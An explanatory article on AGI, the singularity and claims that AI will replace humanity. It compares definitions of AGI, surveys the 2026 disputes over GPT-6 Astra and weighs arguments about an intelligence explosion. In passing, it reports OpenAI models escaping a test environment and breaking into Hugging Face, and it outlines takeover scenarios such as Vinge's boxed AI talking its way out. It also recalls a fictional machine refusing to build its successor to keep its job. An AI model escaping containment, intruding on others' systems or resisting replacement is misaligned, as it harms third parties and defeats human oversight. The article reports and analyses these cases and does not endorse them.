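# Artificial general intelligence, the singularity and the claim that they will soon replace humanity

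## What AGI, the singularity and "replacing humanity" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to predict. Discussions of the two often include the claim that AI will soon replace humanity. This claim covers quite different forecasts, in which humans lose their work, their control over events, their lives, or their place to a successor.

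On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he expects the next generation of AI models, given a lot of computing power, to invent things nobody could before, from new chips to space elevators. He gave no date for the singularity and no test for telling when it has begun. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that there is no agreed threshold either, and Altman told his hosts that he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

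Altman also did not name anyone whom AI would replace. In the edited translation that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published as *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he insists that people must keep control of the future and that no single company, model or person should hold too much power. He wants AI companies to accept common limits on recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps to build its more capable successor, because he is not very confident that people would be unharmed if it were unlimited. His position makes this a serious warning about control, but he does not predict that AI will soon replace humanity.

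Altman's earlier remarks make the timing harder to pin down. In 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon". In July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said "We're now, like, in the singularity". He has thus placed humanity past the singularity, then in it, then on the eve of it, which is the wrong order for an event with a definite threshold. The journalists who covered him had to supply their own definitions, which differed. ABC News defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, Stanciuc as the point at which people can no longer follow the changes, and Sanders as the point at which AI escapes human control and comprehension.

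AGI and superintelligence are a little easier to define, though people dispute the details. AGI is AI that matches human performance, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every cognitive field. Both definitions assume that ability rises along a scale and passes the human level. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Müller (2020) objects that leading writers on the singularity assume such a scale without examining it. The objection has some practical force because a system can be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another, so there may be no single day when it reaches human level. In 凤凰网's version of the December interview, Altman named mathematics as the field of greatest progress in 2026, but had no strong intuition about how much slower progress will be where AI has to wait for data from the physical world.

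### The meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its best-known technological meaning. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge argued that it would be brought about by greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He reasoned that animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge noticed the effect first among his fellow science-fiction writers, who found "an opaque wall across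 the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

This singularity is a limit to prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument for its strictest form in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, so to know what a superhuman mind will do, you would have to be as intelligent as it is. This doesn't rule out every prediction, since a weak player who cannot foresee a single move can still foresee who will win. But anyone who accepts the argument in full cannot consistently say with confidence that AI will replace humanity, because that is a prediction about what happens after the singularity. Vinge himself said that he had only analogies for what would come afterwards.

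Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses "singularity" for the outcome of steadily accelerating change. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes it as a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. Kurzweil argues that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so growth is exponential, although people intuitively expect it to be linear. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that basis, the twentieth century produced about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would produce about 20,000 years' worth. The evidence he trusts most is the price of computing. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when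 the earlier book came out.

The price trend is real evidence about computing, but weaker evidence about "progress" as a whole, which has no unit of measurement. The word "near" is also a problem. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon after explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee. It has the same shape everywhere, and the apparent bend moves when the graph is redrawn on another scale. Altman conceded this in 2025 when he wrote that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If so, every generation can feel that a great change is close, and the claim that it will come this decade needs further evidence.

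An intelligence explosion would be such a fact. In the classic statement of the idea, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. It keeps growing if each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, it dies out, however intelligent the first machine was. Unlike in Kurzweil's account, the pace of progress can depart sharply from past trends.

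Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together, although their strong versions contradict one another. Someone who extends the trend in computer chips to the year 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which Vinge held to be impossible. They are also assuming that progress will stay on its old curve after such minds take over the research, which an intelligence explosion would rule out. The milder versions are compatible, because change can accelerate, lead to machines that improve themselves, and make the future hard to predict.

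Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a point at which a function has no defined value, such as 1/x at x = 0. In a growth process, it is the date at which a quantity would become infinite. If a quantity N grows in proportion to its size, dN/dt = aN, its growth is exponential, so it doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite. If it grows in proportion to its square, dN/dt = aN², the solution is N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)), which goes to infinity as t approaches t₀. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, the next three take 16, 8 and 4, and infinitely many fit into 64 years.

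In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of almost exactly this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. The model differed from ordinary exponential growth because people, unlike bacteria in a dish, can think, so a larger population may find ways to grow faster still (Hart, 2026, *News just in*). The curve fitted the past well, but it implied about 45 billion people in November 2022, when the United Nations put the real figure at 8 billion. Von Foerster expected some social, biological or ecological limit to keep the population within bounds, according to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Any model in which AI capability goes to infinity must likewise stop being true by the date it gives for infinity, and the useful question is how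 far growth gets before then. Kurzweil calls his own use of the word "singularity" a metaphor and says that growth rates will stay finite.

### Four senses of replacement

None of these meanings includes the replacement of anybody. That is a separate claim, and it comes in at least four forms.

Replacement at work means AI and robots do the tasks people now do for pay. Vinge expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs" until it caused true technological unemployment. Altman wrote in 2025 of "whole classes of jobs going away", though he expected people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution.

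Replacement in control means that AI systems, rather than people, determine what happens to society. This could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people responsible for them. Vinge compared the AI's situation to that of a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would happen to open the door. Control could also pass to AI through gradual disempowerment, in which ministries, courts and companies hand over one decision after another because AI decides faster and better, until nobody can take the decisions back.

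Replacement by extinction means that people die out and AI remains. Müller describes two ways a superintelligent system might cause this. It might have preferences that conflict with human existence, or it might not care about humans and destroy them while doing something else.

Replacement by succession means that AI, or people merged with AI, takes humanity's place as its heir, by choice or with approval. Kurzweil expects people to extend their brains with artificial neurons until no distinction remains between human and machine. He would reject the word "replacement" because he considers the resulting world "still human". Whether he is right depends on what one thinks a human being is, which can't be settled by measuring AI.

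Each of the four can happen without at least some of the others, although people often treat them as stages of one process. Suppose machines do nearly all paid work and citizens live on a share of what the machines produce. The citizens could still vote, change the law and have the machines switched off, at least for as long as their power did not depend on anyone needing their labour. It is just as possible for people to keep their jobs and lose political control. Robots might remain scarce and expensive, so that everyone still has a job, while AI systems give people instructions and decide who gets credit, which weapons an army buys and what a government does next.

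Humanity could lose control without dying out. Chimpanzees still exist, although they do not decide what happens to their forests. Extinction would end both work and control, but people would not have to lose those first. A sudden takeover could kill people who had jobs and elections the week before. A slow merger with machines that people chose freely could also change the species without anyone losing power.

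Other cases look like replacement by AI but are not. Vinge repeats a dark remark by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. In that scenario, some people are still in charge and have used machines to do without everyone else.

### What a near-term version needs

For AI to replace humanity soon, in any of these senses, a chain of things has to hold:

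1. The systems exist.
2. They are cheap and numerous enough to matter to a whole society.
3. They take over what people now do or decide.
4. People cannot stop this, or do not.
5. All of it happens within about ten years.

The leading candidates for such systems are language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and solve problems. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and increasing it has been a main way to make models more capable. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little or no help. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A high score is good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the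 set, but weaker evidence that it could do somebody's job, because a job includes tasks that nobody wrote down.

Machines that can do a job may still be too few to replace the people who do it. Altman argued in 2025 that the cost of machine intelligence should fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses as the building of data centres is automated. For physical work, he described a hypothetical in which people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. The claim that AI will replace humanity depends on such robots if it means that machines will do all work, or survive without people to maintain them, but not if it concerns only office work.

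Next, the systems have to take something over. For jobs and for gradual disempowerment, people must do the handing over, and they may have reasons to hold back. Altman thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because humans care about other humans and not much about machines. A takeover doesn't need people's consent, but it does need an AI that acts against its developers' intentions, which would be a failure of alignment. Altman describes the alignment problem as guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His everyday example of failure is the social media feed, which serves users' wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they would want on reflection. In a more alarming case in July 2026, ABC News reports, OpenAI's models got out of a closed testing environment during a test of their capabilities and broke into another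 company, Hugging Face, for material that would help them complete the test. That was a failure of both alignment and containment, though still a long way from control over a society.

Vinge thought people could not stop the process. He argued that automation gives such a great advantage in business and war that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Altman's call for common limits depends on Vinge being wrong. A limit that every leading company accepted would meet part of the objection, because nobody would fall behind by obeying it. Müller notes that how hard it is to control a superintelligence depends to a significant extent on how quickly it emerges. People can notice and correct a mistake over decades, but they may not get the chance if it emerges within weeks.

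The ten-year limit makes the claim less likely to come true, because all five steps must happen within the same decade. If each step has an 80 percent chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 77 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and splitting a forecast into steps can make it look less likely than it is, since a system good enough to complete the first step may also meet much of what the others require. Still, someone who is sure of the first step but has not thought about the other four has no grounds for being sure of the conclusion.

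In his famous forecast, Vinge named the kind of system he expected, explained the runaway that would follow, and gave a range of dates based on trends in computer hardware. But when he wrote that "the human era will be ended", he left open what would happen to humans. He considered extinction, a life like that of animals among people, and the hope of becoming something greater himself. So for each version of the claim, one has to ask which system it refers to, in what sense that system would replace people, by what mechanism and when, and what reason there is to believe the date.

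## The 2025 definition of AGI and the dispute over whether it has arrived

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for AGI, so that people who argue about whether it is near can agree on how to recognise it. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, so the definition has support from people who often disagree about AI. The paper defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The comparison is with one person, so the system does not have to match the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it does not have to make money.

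Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by finding groups of mental tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. The researchers left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten from the rest, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. Each of the ten counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means AGI.

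| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
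| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (percent)** | | **27** | **57** |

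Each ability has parts with their own points. Memory retrieval, for instance, is worth ten points, six for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. Both models got four points for fluency and none for not making things up.

The definition describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions, so anyone can do the grading and it is harder for a company to train a model on the answers. But two careful graders could reach different totals. The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose two points, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 percent represents mastery of all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies.

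Hendrycks and colleagues still list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so the November 2026 paper on cognitive coevolution had to use the 2025 figures. Therefore, none of the models that people argued about in 2026 has an official score under the most careful definition available.

### What the average hides

Suppose one system gets full marks for nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage, while another gets nine points out of ten for everything. Both score 90 percent. The second would be slightly weak at everything, while the first would start each workday having forgotten its colleagues' names, the previous day's corrections and how the client likes the accounts laid out. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

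The problem arises because the total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so strength in one ability makes up for absence in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, observes that a system with 90 percent on speed gets nine points for it even if it remembers nothing between sessions. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the forgetful system 0 and leave the all-rounder at 90. It would also give GPT-5 a 0, even though GPT-5 can do calculus. The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57 percent to about 32.

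Developers usually work around the missing memory by putting everything relevant, such as a company's entire program code, into the model's context window, the text that it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. An employer might reasonably reply that a workaround is as good as real memory if the work gets done, but by that standard, whether AGI has arrived depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

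### Three definitions and one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model the ARC Prize Foundation tested when it launched the benchmark scored below 1 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with that software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

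Astra is probably not AGI by the 2025 definition. It would surely gain points for reasoning, since the games require inferring an unstated rule, for which GPT-5 scored nothing. But Astra does not keep the notation it invents for a game and cannot build on it in the next task, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. If its score for memory storage is still zero, its total cannot exceed 90 percent.

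Google DeepMind's 2023 definition divides AGI into levels. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, it compares a system with skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging one's own work. A system that outperforms half of those adults is "competent AGI", one that outperforms 90 percent is "expert AGI", and one that outperforms everybody is superintelligent. Below these is "emerging AGI", a level that DeepMind's researchers thought AI had already reached by 2025. Astra is therefore at least emerging AGI, but whether it is competent depends on the tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which is far beyond the median skilled adult. But the human players of ARC-AGI-3 were members of the general public, so beating them does not show how Astra compares with skilled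 people.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that for almost any job you would rather hire the AI. He thought the models of early 2026 clearly did not meet this definition, and Bauschard (2026) found in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show that Astra met it either. Much valuable work is also physical, and no language model can do it without a robot.

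So the same model falls short of AGI, is a low grade of AGI, or has not come close, depending on the definition. ARC Prize uses another definition, the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declined to call Astra AGI despite its nearly perfect score. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* did call Astra AGI, using criteria the consultancy had published a year before. It is odd to call Forrester's "competent AGI" general, because it works within a specific domain under close supervision.

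### The arguments of 2026

In February 2026, before Astra existed, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. They wanted to judge machines by the kind of evidence people accept from one another. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of this evidence: ordinary conversation; olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. The researchers held that models had passed the first two, and that nobody should insist on the third because hardly any human meets it. They also rejected several other requirements, including freedom from error, because intelligent people misremember things, and a working body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized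 speech.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection of machines. It also applies to the missing memory. A person with severe amnesia can still reason, talk and solve problems, and we would not deny that person general intelligence, though we would not expect them to run a department. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the essay, objects that the four switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. This matters because forecasts about replacement depend on what a system can get done, and a mind can be general without being able to do most jobs.

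Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered in *Nature* and at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that success on benchmarks is different from coping with new situations, which is what the term AGI originally referred to. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same rating, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. They also wrote that in mathematics, models mostly recombined known techniques to solve obscure problems. But AI has since helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam*.

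The dispute became public in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch. Huxiu reports that when asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was impressive and apparently a real advance, but not proof of AGI. He thought the important question was how robust its new abilities were.

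Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester), and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Nvidia, whose chips Astra was trained on, had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company and said that it already existed. His September post did not mention that definition.

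An incentive to make a claim is grounds for checking it rather than rejecting it. The missing definition is the greater weakness, because the claim can't be checked without one. Marcus had a definition, since he had signed the 2025 paper, but in September he pointed instead to ten tasks from a 2024 bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. One is to write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester complains, with some justice, that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus would have answered Huang better by grading Astra on the paper's ten abilities.

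### Best performance and reliable performance

Marcus's question about robustness is easier to test than the question of whether AGI has arrived. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions for their benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, in 136 groups of four close variants. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in 16 tries across a group, and on all 16.

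The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. In groups of 16 tries, it always got at least one right, and it got all 16 right in 92.4 percent of groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2 percent of the time on a single try, got at least one right in 99.3 percent of groups and got all 16 right in 63.0 percent. The gap between the two models is therefore under seven points on one try but 29 points when every try has to succeed. A demonstration shows something close to the single-try or at-least-one figure, but anyone who leaves a model to process invoices all night needs it to be right every time.

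If errors were simply random, a model that scored 97.8 percent on each try would get all 16 tries right only about 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions each time. An employer can work around these consistent failures more easily than errors that could turn up anywhere, provided that someone has found them. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

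A single person answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask anyone the same question four times, so nobody knows whether humans would do better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the strict measure. The selection of questions also favoured people, because at least one model had already answered each question wrongly and at least three of four human testers had solved each of the originals.

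Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and mathematics. Across 19 kinds of task, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). This supports Müller's doubts that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

Reliability falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours if it only had to succeed half the time, but for 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80 percent of the time. A business that cannot check the results would care about the shorter figure, and would often want a success rate well above 80 percent.

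### What a system could still lack

Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat a model's score of 100 percent as a prediction of automation. They use separate terms for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones ("Replacement AI"), and systems that can carry out all of AI research without human help ("Recursive AI"). Either could arrive before or after AGI.

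Cost is one reason to treat them separately. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts. Prices may fall quickly, but a score on a cognitive test can't be used to predict when they will, or how many copies of a system the available chips and electricity could run.

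The definition also does not require autonomy, so a model could pass every test without ever starting anything on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

An AI does not have to meet any of these definitions to be given authority. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco whose owners let an AI run it. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Institutions could likewise hand far more important decisions to systems that are not AGI by any of these standards.

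Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of an AI takeover, would rather drop the term AGI and forecast something with visible consequences. At the start of 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed watching for a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that would let them go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Unlike a test score, this standard includes physical work and scale, and AI would not meet it until the necessary machinery had been built and connected, even if it could do all the work in principle. She chose it partly because misaligned AI that killed everyone before this point would also destroy itself. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

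## Good's intelligence explosion and Chalmers's version of the argument

A machine could meet every definition of AGI without ever improving further, but many people expect AI to go far beyond the human level because of the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

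Good thought the early stages would be the hard part. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had written that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but guessed that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

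Good's argument has gaps. His definition makes the first machine a better designer than any person, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine's successors will keep improving at design rather than at something else. If people built the first machine and it designs better than they do, it can build something better than itself, but that improvement may be tiny and the next one even smaller. The argument also requires that there be no ceiling just above the human level. In 1962 Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He admitted in a note that a brain above a certain size might be as hard to organise as an overgrown business or country, but he found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more acceptable, among them that a larger head would make people top-heavy.

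### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

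1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", which are wars, decisions and other events that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think that no intelligence explosion will happen in the next ten years.

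For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that we would find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved however rare such planets were.

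The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily change the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems came from machine learning, which makes the premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

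The third premise, which produces the explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose the gains shrink by half each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Both series begin with the same 10 percent gain, so we could not tell which one we were in after seeing an AI build a better AI only once.

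The argument also needs a scale on which to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. To avoid relying on a single measure of intelligence, he offers a second version with two abilities. The first, such as programming, must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. The second is an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning, which must rise when the first rises far enough. This version deals with the objection that general intelligence may not exist, but adds the assumption that the two abilities rise together.

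Among the defeaters, Chalmers takes disasters and shortages of energy or money seriously, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to continue. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not prevent the development of such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Machines might be less willing to create their successors. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. Chalmers adds that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating successors might be enough to start the process, unless other systems of the same level held it back.

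### Could human-level AI be impossible?

If the first premise is false, the other two don't matter. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the necessary computation grows out of all proportion to the size of the problem. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with what people do in them. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that chooses a human-like behaviour more often than chance would:

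Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that counts as human-like in situation s, and ε is a margin that must not become negligible as the situations get larger. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that a method for doing this efficiently would solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The problem is to tell whether some short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss.

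Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified the mistake. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these are too hard to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be infeasible to reverse. Human behaviour is much more regular, since chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would show that a program can't learn to classify the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection, which programs were already doing in 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown only that some tasks are too hard to learn, which was already known, and not that behaving like a human is one of them. Guerzhoy does not claim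 to have proved that it can be learned.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, think AGI is impossible for a different reason. They argue that a computer can only run a model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a natural and social environment. Their main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the long-run average along one path equals the average over all possible paths, so a long enough record of the past shows what to expect. They borrow a counterexample from economics, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players rises by 5 percent a round, but a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. They hold that human life is non-ergodic too. A learning system's results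 carry over to new cases if those cases come from the same distribution as its training data, and they argue that in human life the cases never quite do.

This shows that good results in training don't guarantee good results later, though later results may still be good. People also learn only from the past, and they get by in the same changing world without an adequate mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith object to brain emulation because, they argue, even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. But each of us is only one such path, and an artificial system that did as well as one person would be human-level AI. Their stronger objection is that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Chalmers answered a similar objection about complexity in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article. He thought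 a few centuries would be enough to capture the structure that matters for intelligent behaviour, and that artificial evolution could take a different route from natural evolution.

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign that the solutions had been in the models' training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a set built to limit such leaks, leading models scored about 23 percent at its release, against more than 70 percent for comparable models on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also longer and harder. Leaked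 solutions in the older set make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct programs make it look worse.

Leaked answers cannot explain Astra's success at unfamiliar games later in 2026, or AI's contribution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had no answer to leak. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and mathematics are closed worlds, unlike a conversation or a career. That would be a fair reason to doubt that such systems can already do most jobs, but it falls far short of proving that no machine will ever be able to.

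### Thorstad's case against lasting growth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an unusual forecast needs unusually strong evidence, which its supporters haven't supplied, though he doesn't call this growth physically impossible.

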